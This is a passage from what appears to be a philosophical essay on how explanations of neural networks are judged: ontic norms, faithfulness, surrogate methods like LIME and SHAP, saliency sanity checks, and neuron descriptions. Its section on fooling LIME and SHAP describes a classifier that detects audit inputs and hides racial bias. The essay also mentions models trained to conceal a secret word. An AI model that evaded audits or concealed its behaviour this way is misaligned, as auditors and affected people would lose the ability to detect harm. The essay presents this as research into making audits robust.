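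Bokulich still requires a fiction to support correct inferences about the phenomenon and to give real understanding of it. She calls the gravitational force a "credentialed" fiction, because physicists have shown that Newton's theory closely approximates Einstein's for slow-moving bodies in weak gravity. She also makes an exception for what she calls projects in ontology, which aim to find out what exists in some domain. For these, the representation has to be true, at least to some degree. Someone who asks which steps a neural network carries out seems to have that aim, so Bokulich's defence of fictions does little to support a made-up account of those steps. It may do more to support an account that deliberately simplifies the real steps.

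### Accuracy, intelligibility and generality

Once both camps are judging representations, they can ask which norms a good one must satisfy. Illari proposed that the two camps stop treating this as a contest. In *Reconciling ontic and epistemic constraints on mechanistic explanation, epistemically*, van Eck summarizes her position as the view that a good mechanistic explanation must describe mechanisms in the world in a way that lets people understand how they work. Van Eck adds that researchers can achieve neither aim until they have discovered what the mechanism and its parts are for. For instance, someone who did not know that the heart pumps blood would have trouble deciding which facts about its valves to report.

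Sheredos doubts that the two kinds of norm can be combined so easily. Scientists also want explanations to be general, and generality can conflict with accuracy. The more closely a model follows the details of one nerve cell, the fewer other cells it will fit. More fundamentally, he argues that a general explanation has no single mechanism to describe accurately. A textbook diagram of the action potential depicts the typical neuron, but no such neuron exists to compare it with. An ontic theorist could answer that universals exist, so "the neuron" names something real beyond individual neurons. Bokulich thinks it more reasonable to concede that accuracy does not always take priority.

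The objection is strongest against the claim that something counts as an explanation only if it matches some particular mechanism. It has less force against Illari, because her account doesn't require every explanation to be general. Kästner and Haueis similarly leave generality out of their account because, they say, a description of a mechanism that occurs only once can still make a phenomenon intelligible.

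Kästner and Haueis are more interested in how the norms of accuracy and intelligibility guide research before anyone has a finished explanation. Researchers follow each norm by adopting more specific constraints to narrow their search. To make a nerve cell intelligible, they might assume that it consists of nearly independent parts and study them one at a time. To describe it accurately, they might consider only models that include a step already known from experiments, such as the release and reabsorption of a chemical signal within five milliseconds.

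Bechtel and Robert Richardson stress the first sort of constraint in their work on discovery, while Craver and Lindley Darden stress the second. Kästner and Haueis argue that each pair implicitly relies on both. The assumption that a system has nearly independent parts succeeds or fails only when someone applies it to a real system, and the outcome depends on how that system is organised. Conversely, researchers cannot use known facts about a system to correct a model until someone has tried to make sense of the system and produced one.

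According to Kästner and Haueis, scientists looking for a mechanism have to pick out a pattern from its background, using models and experiments that make it stand out. They also have to identify the components that implement the pattern, which shows which of their descriptions were successful. Kästner and Haueis hold that the norms of intelligibility and accuracy both apply throughout, though one would expect intelligibility to matter more in finding the pattern and accuracy to matter more in finding its components. The study of the addition network fits this picture quite well. Describing the activations as waves of a few frequencies made them intelligible, and removing those frequencies tested whether the network relied on them.

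### Where the camps agree

Bechtel and Abrahamsen started from the fact that a mechanistic explanation can be wrong about the world, and everyone in the epistemic camp discussed here accepts this. Wright says that mechanistic explanations would be "feckless fictions" if there were no mechanisms to represent. Even Bokulich, who welcomes some fictions, wants scientists to check those fictions against what they know to be true.

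Neither camp accepts successful prediction as proof that an explanation is right. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give the example that, in the last phase of storing energy from food in molecules of ATP, a cell's ratio of oxygen consumed to ATP produced does not exceed 1:3. Anyone who knows this limit can predict the most ATP that a given amount of oxygen will yield, but Bechtel and Abrahamsen say that the limit would not satisfy a biologist as an explanation. The explanation is that the main process for making ATP occurs three times in the chain of reactions. Craver's rival models of the nerve cell, one with ion channels and the other with black holes, show that even an account of a mechanism can be false when its predictions are correct.

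## What an explanation of a neural network has to be true of

We know what would make an explanation of the nerve cell's mechanism true, because its membrane either has ion channels or it doesn't. This is harder to say for a neural network, because looking inside one reveals only numbers and the operations that turn them into other numbers. In defining mechanistic interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to specify what an explanation of a network should match.

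### Four conditions

They define mechanistic interpretability as seeking explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They call an explanation that meets all four conditions "valid", which means only that it is the right kind of explanation, so a valid explanation may still be a poor one.

A model-level explanation is about the network and not the software around it. A language model only computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. A chatbot adds at least a procedure for choosing among the pieces, and often tools or further models. An explanation of a chatbot's answer based on the reasoning it wrote out beforehand is about the whole system, so it is not model-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the field arrived at this restriction by historical accident. The restriction also has a drawback, because people deal with whole systems, and studying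 one network may reveal as little about a group of interacting networks as studying one bird reveals about a flock.

A causal-mechanistic explanation gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. "Ice cream sells well on days with shark attacks" fails because it reports a correlation, and "The heart exists to pump blood" fails because it gives a purpose. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" also fails because it cites a law without giving the steps. An account of how heated atoms vibrate harder and move apart would pass. Hempel's explanation of the thermometer would fall short wherever it relies on a law of expansion without showing how the expansion happens.

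*Evaluating Explanations* says that falsifiable explanations yield testable predictions. Suppose someone claimed that the addition network has a feel for remainders that leaves no trace in its weights, activations or answers. No experiment could count against this claim, so it would not be falsifiable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the ontic condition with an imagined explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. The explanation gives a cause for every step, but it fails the condition because the aether does not exist. Their example from machine learning, a theory of "circuit efficiency", is more debatable.

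The theory concerns grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right early on but handles new examples well only after much more training, as the addition network did. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to competition between two circuits, a circuit being a set of components responsible for some behaviour. One circuit memorises the training examples and the other computes answers by a general method. Training favours confident right answers, which require large scores, called logits. But it usually also penalises large weights, so that the quantity it reduces is

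error on the training examples + α · ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Memorising is quick to learn, but it becomes less efficient with each example added, while a general method handles new examples at no extra cost. Given enough examples, the general circuit is the more efficient one, and training gradually shifts weight to it.

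The theory implies a critical number of training examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned the general method would lose it if they continued training it on far fewer examples than this, and that a network trained on close to this number would settle at middling accuracy. They observed both effects, which were new. In one run near the critical number, accuracy on unseen examples levelled off at 83%.

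Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanation non-ontic because it relies on a hypothesised measure, efficiency. That reason is hard to accept as it stands, because logits and weights can be measured, and a ratio between them is no more fictional than the density of a metal. Varma and colleagues do use a fiction in one simulation, which replaces each circuit with a fixed lookup table of adjustable strength, but only to show that their assumptions are enough to produce grokking. A better reason for keeping the theory out of mechanistic interpretability is that it has a different explanandum, namely why training favours one circuit over another. The explanation would be the same whether the winning circuit used rotations on a circle or some other method.

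### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers try to extract this explanation. They call it the "ur-explanation" and define it as the ideal explanation of what the network does over some range of inputs, in terms of the computations the network performs on its internal representations.

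They believe in the ur-explanation because networks generalise. An equation and a starting point can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions because the motion has structure. Likewise, a network that does well on examples outside its training data must have learned some structure, since a list of the training examples would not help with new ones. They concede that some networks only memorise, or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and that the ur-explanation is then not very interesting.

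Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding which patterns of activations are representations. In the addition network, a pattern represents the number 55 if an observer can tell from the pattern that the input was 55, if the network does worse when someone removes that information, and if copying the pattern into a run with a different input makes the network answer as though it had received 55. The last criterion matters because a pattern can represent something only if it can also misrepresent.

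*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, here the pattern of activations, from its content, here the number 55. Researchers use the word "feature" for both. An explanation can correctly identify the activations that drive an answer and still be wrong about what they represent.

The ur-explanation is closer to what Craver means by an ontic explanation than anything in the four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use their ontic condition to reject the story about the aether, but nobody could use "ontic" in Craver's sense to reject a proposed explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) point out in *What is Interpretability?* that on the strong ontic view, every existing network would automatically have an explanation, which is not what people want when they call for explainable AI. Ayonrinde and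 Jaburi avoid this by applying their ontic condition to what researchers write.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation ontic if the things it mentions exist. For Salmon, causes were also part of what made an explanation ontic, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi make them a separate condition. They count "the cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" as ontic, because the atoms are real, but not as causal-mechanistic, because the explanation has gaps.

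### Matching outputs and matching steps

With the ur-explanation as a target, Ayonrinde and Jaburi can define what it is for an explanation to fit a network. Suppose an explanation E is precise enough for someone to run it as a program. Let D be the distribution of inputs that E is meant to cover. For an input u from D, let xᵢ(u) be the network's activations at layer i, where a layer is one stage of its calculation, and let sᵢ(u) be the values that E gives for that layer. E has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that

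sᵢ(u) ≈ xᵢ(u) at every layer i, for inputs u from D.

Behavioural faithfulness requires agreement only at the end:

E(u) ≈ M(u) for inputs u from D,

where M(u) is the network's output. The remainder rule has nearly perfect behavioural faithfulness. It supplies no intermediate values, so it has no explanatory faithfulness to measure.

Researchers cannot compare an explanation directly with the ideal one, because nobody has written the ideal one down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that it would be a remarkable coincidence for an explanation to be far from the truth if it correctly predicts the activations layer after layer and the representations it mentions pass tests in which researchers alter them. They consider Nanda and colleagues' account of the addition network a success of this kind.

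But a full copy of the network also meets the standard. Its activations match the original's at every layer for every input, yet it is just as hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this problem, observing that a complete record of the calculation for one input is a formal proof that the network gives its output, but is neither concise nor illuminating. They want explanations to compress in a way that helps people understand, which a zip file does not do. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore lists simplicity among the virtues for choosing between valid explanations, and offers several ways to measure it, such as the length of the description.

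Erasmus and colleagues would say that the copy, despite its fault, is an explanation. They hold that a list of every weight in a medical network, together with the numbers that encode an image, explains how the network classified the image, because the classification follows deductively. Added complexity may make an explanation harder to understand, but in their view it never stops it from being an explanation. This position is consistent, and it is right that the copy's fault is not falsehood. It also implies that researchers had explanations of their networks from the start and are looking for something else, which Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation, the process of turning one explanation into another that people can understand better.

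The formal definition has another gap, because a table of the addition network's activations for every pair of numbers would satisfy it. The table matches the network at every layer but doesn't show which activations depend on which. If two parts of a network always had the same value and only one affected the answer, the table would not distinguish them, much as Hempel's model did not distinguish the barometer from the atmosphere. Elsewhere Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be faithful to the network's causal structure at each stage. This definition is better because it rules out the table.

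Even the account of the turning hands does not fit the formal definition easily. Its steps need not match the layers, because a network can carry out two steps in one layer or spread one step over several. Its terms also differ from the activations, since cos(wa) is a single number and a layer's activations form a long list. Comparing the two therefore requires a rule for translating activations into cosines. The theory of causal abstraction then compares the effects of interventions, which change one part while holding the rest fixed, in the account and in the network. Without some check like this, a false account might fit if the translation were flexible enough.

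### Physical process or mathematical object

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ontic condition requires "real, physical entities", but they also describe neural networks as abstract mathematical objects rather than physical ones. If both statements held strictly, no explanation of a network could be ontic.

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman thinks that networks are abstract and concludes that, strictly speaking, they contain no causes. Textbooks introduce a machine-learning system as a function that an optimisation procedure fits to data. He argues that software in general is a specification that many machines can carry out, and that it is distinct from what happens on any of them. He takes it as a sign of this distinction that a machine behaves as specified only if nothing malfunctions. Mathematical objects don't act on each other, so theories of causal explanation do not apply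 to them directly.

Buijsman replaces causation with counterfactual dependence. The output would have been different if the input, a weight or the training data had been different. Such claims are awkward in pure mathematics, where 2 + 2 could not have been 5, so he borrows a theory that evaluates them by considering impossible worlds. He also finds that changes to a network can satisfy the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an intervention once we delete the word "cause".

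The flagpole problem then returns, because we can read an equation in either direction. Some tools calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, and people can often infer a system's training data by examining the trained system. Still, we explain outputs by inputs, not the reverse. Buijsman derives this direction from the causal order of physical runs, since any machine running the software has to execute the earlier steps before the later ones.

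Erasmus and colleagues treat a running network as a causal system. Their example is a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. They count feeding in the image and performing each layer's operations as causal processes, and the signals between units as causal interactions. Together, these processes and interactions lead to the classification. A mechanistic explanation could go down to the electronics, but they would stop at the network's units unless something suggested that the classification depended on the hardware. Buijsman would reply that people who ask about a network want to understand the function it computes, which is the same whatever chip it runs on.

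The dispute makes little difference to most research. Removing five frequencies reduced the addition network's accuracy to chance, and that finding stands whether the frequencies caused the answers or the answers merely depended on them. The dispute matters when a machine goes wrong. If a memory fault makes the addition network print 14, the hardware explains the error, and there is nothing to explain about the abstract network, which still gives 13. The dispute also matters for facts that no series of steps explains. According to a theorem that Buijsman discusses, a system cannot satisfy three common statistical definitions of fairness at once, except in special cases. The theorem explains why a system that is perfectly fair by one definition turns out to be unfair by another, but it describes no mechanism, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes it.

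### Levels of description

Part of the disagreement disappears once we ask which level of description an explanation belongs to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three levels from David Marr, who set them out in his 1982 book on vision:

- The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute.
- The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
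- The implementation level covers what physically carries out those steps.

The remainder rule describes the addition network at the computational level, and the turning hands describe it at the algorithmic level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign the multiplications by weights, and the chips that perform them, to the implementation level. They place explanatory faithfulness at the algorithmic level, because two networks can compute the same function by different steps.

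Marr's scheme suggests a way to keep the ontic condition but drop the word "physical". An algorithmic description is true of a network if the patterns it mentions occur in the activations and depend on one another as described whenever the network works properly. Rotations can meet this standard without being physical objects. The claim that the network adds by carrying digits, as schoolchildren do, would not meet it. Both Buijsman and Erasmus and colleagues could accept this standard.

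The standard does not determine how finely to divide the network. Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that there is one true division. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, as a firing neuron contains channels that open and close, and they see no reason to think the smaller ones are more real. Sparse autoencoders separate a network's activations into simpler components, and the settings researchers choose affect whether they find a few broad components or many narrow ones. Williams and colleagues would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

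Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that explanations depend on the interpreter's theory and purpose. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that each component is active only occasionally and that components add together. Someone who must guarantee that a system is safe also needs a more detailed explanation than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision.

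The ontic condition mostly survives these concessions. A road map and a hiking map of the same valley suit different travellers, but either is wrong if it shows a bridge where there is none. Similarly, an explanation's purpose determines what it should include, but not whether what it includes is true of the network. Dependence on theory is a harder problem. A tool built on the assumption that components add together will report components that do, whether or not the network uses them. Its results then need a check that doesn't rely on the same assumption, such as removing a component and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted.

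### The model and the world

An explanation can be true of a network but false of the things the network makes predictions about. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, imagines that an accurate diagnostic program classifies Jack, a patient with no symptoms, as having a rare disease. When Jack asks why, he may want to know what led the program to its output, or what in his body accounts for the disease. Watson thinks designers of explanation methods often fail to say which question they are answering.

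The question about the program is much easier to answer if the program is fixed and deterministic and researchers can query it without limit. They can change Jack's recorded heart rate, leave everything else alone and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the recorded heart rate made a difference to the program's output. But heart rate may play no part in the disease itself, because it might only accompany an unobserved biological process that does. The altered record might even describe a body that could not exist.

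Watson uses this ambiguity to settle a dispute over how to measure the importance of an input. One method shuffles the values of a single input among the patients and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Critics object that shuffling pregnancy status, for example, forces the model to make predictions about pregnant men. They prefer to measure what an input adds once the other inputs are known. Watson argues that the methods have different targets. Shuffling shows what the model relies on, which an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know, while the critics' measure is better for learning about the patients.

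Mistaking an explanation of a model for an explanation of what it predicts can be dangerous. Watson retells the case of a model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, which rated patients with asthma as low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention improved their chances. It was correct to say that the model lowers its risk estimate for people with asthma, but anyone who concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk might have sent those patients home.

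Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to explain the process being modelled. Let f be the process in the world, h a model trained to approximate it, and g an explanation of h. Reliability is agreement between the outputs of h and those of f, and faithfulness is agreement between g and h. A scientist who wants to learn how f works needs h to be organised like f, and neither measure tests for that.

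Oh and Jin support this with cases of increasing difficulty. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays, and the networks did well on images held back for testing. Maps of what influenced the predictions highlighted, among other things, the left and right markers on the X-rays. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps were faithful. But the positive and negative images came from different sources with different markers, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

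Testing at new hospitals revealed the markers, but it cannot reveal a feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. If sick patients always lie differently on the table, a model that detects posture and a model that detects disease will make the same predictions on every image anyone can collect. To tell the models apart, someone has to alter an image or find a ward where every patient lies the same way, and both require knowledge about patients that is not in the model.

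Finally, Oh and Jin argue that even a model that agrees with the world on every possible input, and relies on nothing spurious, could arrive at its outputs by a different process from the one in the world. A pocket calculator and a network that adds by rotation can agree on every sum, yet we would learn little about how the calculator works from a perfect account of the network. A circuit-level account is more informative than a map of influential pixels, they say, but it too describes the network rather than the world. They allow that an explanation of a model can suggest hypotheses about the world, if other evidence makes them worth testing.

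This conflicts with another part of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's case. Philosophers who think that successful scientific theories are roughly true often argue that the theories' success would otherwise be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend this argument to neural networks, inferring from a network's success in predicting new cases that its representations correspond at least approximately to things in the world. But the X-ray networks also predicted held-back cases well, and a difference in where the images came from explains their success without a miracle.

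Oh and Jin argue that reliability and faithfulness can't justify a belief about the world's structure, because a model with the wrong structure could have both. This overstates their case, since almost any evidence short of proof is compatible with the belief being false. A defender of the miracle argument could say that success makes shared structure probable, though not certain. To show that, however, they would have to know how often accurate models are organised like the things they model, and they could find that out only by studying those things independently.

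## Explanations built to reproduce outputs

People who need an explanation of a model often can't look inside it, or would learn little if they did. They can still feed it inputs and record its outputs. A common approach is to fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates those outputs, and offer it as the explanation. According to Watson, the most widely used explanation methods do this for one prediction at a time.

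### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best known of these methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It works for any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. Suppose a program classifies a message from an online forum as being about atheism rather than Christianity. To explain this with LIME, someone would:

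- describe the message in terms a person can follow, such as a list of the words in it, even if the program uses something more complicated;
- make many variants of the message by deleting words at random;
- run the program on every variant and record the probability it gives to "atheism";
- give each variant a weight, which is smaller the more it differs from the original;
- fit a weighted sum of a few words to the recorded probabilities.

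Let f be the program, x the message and g a candidate surrogate. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The term L measures how badly the surrogate fits the program near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the variants z, and z′ lists which of the original words z still contains. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The term Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make it zero for surrogates that use up to K words and infinite for those that use more. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so they first select K words with a standard statistical procedure and then fit the surrogate's weights.

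In the forum example, which comes from the LIME paper, the program classified 94% of held-back messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. A surrogate can therefore expose a serious fault that is not visible in the accuracy figure.

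Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME can't handle. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of important patches can't show that the colour of the whole picture is responsible. And if the model's output changes in a complicated way even close to x, no weighted sum will fit it well. They suggest measuring the fit on the variants and reporting it to the user. The fit would measure behavioural faithfulness near one input.

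Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes a game in which the features of an input are the players and the prediction is the payout they share. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants a 40% chance of repaying on average but gives Ana 90%. With only her income known, the figure would be 70%, and with only her debts known, 50%. Her income adds 30 points if we count it first and 40 if we count it after her debts, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. The same calculation gives her debts 15, and together the two values account for the whole 50-point gap between Ana and the average applicant. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of assigning additive contributions like these has a certain set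 of desirable properties.

A model usually needs a value for every feature, so SHAP simulates not knowing Ana's debts by replacing them with values from a set of background records. Like LIME, it therefore relies on the model's outputs for made-up inputs.

### The postcode rule

In a hypothetical set of 100 loan records, each applicant is in a high or low income band and a high or low postcode band. The two bands match in 95 records. The lender's model approves everyone in the high income band, refuses everyone else and ignores postcodes. An outsider who has the decisions and the postcodes, but not the incomes, fits a rule that approves applicants in the high postcode band and refuses the rest. This rule reproduces 95% of the model's outputs.

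The rule matches the pattern of decisions, so it usually predicts how the model will treat applicants like these. A regulator might also care that the lender refuses most people from certain postcodes, whatever the reason.

The rule is wrong about how the model decides. It implies that an applicant with a low income could get a loan by moving to a better postcode, but the model would still refuse her. In a population where the two bands agree only half the time, the rule would reproduce only 50% of the outputs, although the model had not changed. Even if the bands had agreed in all 100 of the original records, and the rule had matched every decision, it would still have been wrong about the reasons for those decisions.

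We also can't use the rule to work out whether the applicant would get the loan if she had a pay rise and stayed where she was, because the rule has no variable for income.

Someone who can query the model could find the mistake by submitting invented applications that change the income but keep the postcode. LIME and SHAP make changes of this kind, so if they had both columns, they should attribute the model's decisions to income. Their use of invented inputs is an advantage here, but it also makes it possible to deceive them.

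### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered records these methods generate rarely look like real ones. A dishonest developer could therefore build a classifier e that behaves differently on each:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where f is a biased classifier and ψ a harmless one. They tried this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased classifier used nothing but race or, in the German data, gender. The harmless one used an innocuous feature, usually one they had invented so that it had no correlation with race. A third program, which they trained to tell real records from altered ones, decided which classifier to use.

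On held-back data, LIME ranked the innocuous feature first for every defendant and community, and for 91% of the loan applicants. Yet on real records the combined classifier made the same decisions as the biased one. SHAP was harder to fool. Attacks that used one innocuous feature displaced race or gender from first place for all the communities, but for only about 85% of the defendants and loan applicants. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also matched the biased one on only 75% to 91% of real records, so they concealed somewhat less bias.

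The experiment shows that a dishonest developer could mislead LIME in this way, not that ordinary models do. The attack failed when the third program couldn't distinguish real records from altered ones, so making the altered records more realistic might help prevent it. *SHLIME* (2025) is one later attempt to prevent such attacks. But income and postcode nearly always go together in realistic loan records, so the model's outputs will seldom reveal which of them it uses. An auditor needs unusual records to separate the two, but a model designed to deceive can detect those records.

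### Maps of important pixels

Saliency maps, a popular kind of explanation for image classifiers, highlight the parts of a picture that matter most to the prediction. The simplest version uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for a label would change if each pixel x changed slightly. Computing the gradient uses the network's weights, but the map describes only how the output depends on the input.

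Designers often judged these maps by how sensible they looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two stricter tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorising, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

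Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and those of GradCAM, a method that works from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back to the pixels, gave almost the same picture even when all the weights were random. Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, for example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had random weights, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures that closely resemble some saliency maps.

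*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the tests depend on the task and data. In pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave maps clearly different from those of a random network. So a method that fails the original test may still be useful for some tasks. Passing the test shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but the map may still be incorrect.

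### Rudin's objection

Even a saliency map that highlights the right pixels doesn't show what the network does with them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two maps for one photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, though one shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute.

Rudin thinks people should not explain opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high, as in decisions about bail or medical treatment. One of her arguments is that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation agreed with the model completely, we could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and we may not know in which cases.

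I think this argument's conclusion is too strong. An explanation can leave things out without being false. For example, "This model ignores postcodes" is true of the lender's model but cannot replace it. Simplified explanations may also help people understand a model that they could not follow in full. A substitute that exactly reproduces a network's outputs does not necessarily make the network intelligible, as the remainder rule shows.

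Rudin's argument about explanations that agree with a model for the wrong reasons is much better. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and that it may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In that case, an automated explanation such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match most of the predictions and still misdescribe the calculation, as the postcode rule does. Her argument doesn't settle whether the scores are fair.

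Rudin would call such explanations "summaries of predictions", an accurate name that would prevent some confusion. Her main advice is to use models simple enough to read. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but she reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. Her advice suits tables of data with meaningful columns, where she finds simple and complex models often perform about the same. It is harder to follow for images, where she grants that deep learning has brought large gains in accuracy.

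### When agreement between methods is evidence

If nobody can replace the opaque model, comparing several explanations of it might still help. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that we have more reason to trust an explanation if different methods produce it, provided the methods meet certain conditions. They must target the same thing, such as one particular decision, and should be prone to different errors. Each must also be stable, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Finally, the methods must not keep agreeing in cases where the right answers differ.

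Schuster and Boge use these conditions to interpret earlier failures. A saliency method that gives a trained network and a random one the same map violates the condition requiring different explanations, and so do Rudin's maps of the husky and the flute. Schuster and Boge also cite studies in which LIME and SHAP rarely agree. Their proposal is conceptual, and they concede that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

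Agreement between methods is evidence for an explanation to the extent that they would have been unlikely to agree on it if it were false. Suppose that two methods each wrongly attribute decisions to the postcode in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 4% of cases. But if the errors have a common source, both may be wrong in the same 20%, and the second method adds no evidence. For example, ten surrogates fitted to records without an income column would all attribute decisions to the postcode.

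LIME and SHAP are not fully independent, because both use altered inputs. Slack and colleagues found that classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, but some built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME. To find out how often two methods are wrong together, researchers have to test them on models whose workings they already know. Watson complains that most explanation methods don't come with an estimated error rate.

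### Descriptions of neurons

Even an explanation of a network's internal parts can be judged by how well it predicts their behavior. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented descriptions of all 307,200 neurons (individual units) in the language model GPT-2. Another model, GPT-4, wrote each description after seeing which pieces of text activated the neuron. GPT-4 then used the description to guess the neuron's activations on other text, and the score was the correlation between these guesses and the real activations. Most descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the approach to the features that sparse autoencoders find.

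These descriptions concern internal components, as parts of a mechanism-describing explanation do, but each treats its neuron as a black box, with text going in and an activation coming out. OpenAI acknowledges that the descriptions leave out a neuron's effect on the rest of the network. For instance, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. OpenAI also warns that even high-scoring descriptions may fail on unfamiliar text, since they are "simply describing a correlation".

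Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that fitted each description, and searched a large body of text for anything else that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered half of the examples on which the neurons were active. Among these 300, descriptions with higher original scores did not do better on these tests.

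They also explain how a bad description can score well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The original score used ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. "2001" is rare enough that it would probably appear in none of them, so the description could get a perfect score while being wrong about half of what it covers. Similarly, the postcode rule did well because few of the loan records could show that it was wrong.

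Huang and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these neurons as the descriptions suggest. If some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them the values they have for the year 2000 should make the network answer 2001. In such tests with concepts like verbs and locations, the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions picked out had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Those for numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen because their activations correlated closely with the relevant words. The descriptions therefore did not reliably identify the neurons that affected the answers.

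### Putting activations into words

Newer tools translate a network's activations directly into sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training used about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came next in a text. They tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four kinds of test. Their answers come as plain text with no sign of certainty, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, so users still can't tell a good answer from a guess.

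Training an oracle requires questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

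‖h − R(z)‖²

so a description succeeds if R can use it to recover h. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery, their tools reach 0.6 to 0.8 on Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic. Nothing in the formula requires z to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, they first train both models on ordinary summaries of text and then penalise the verbaliser for departing too far from that style.

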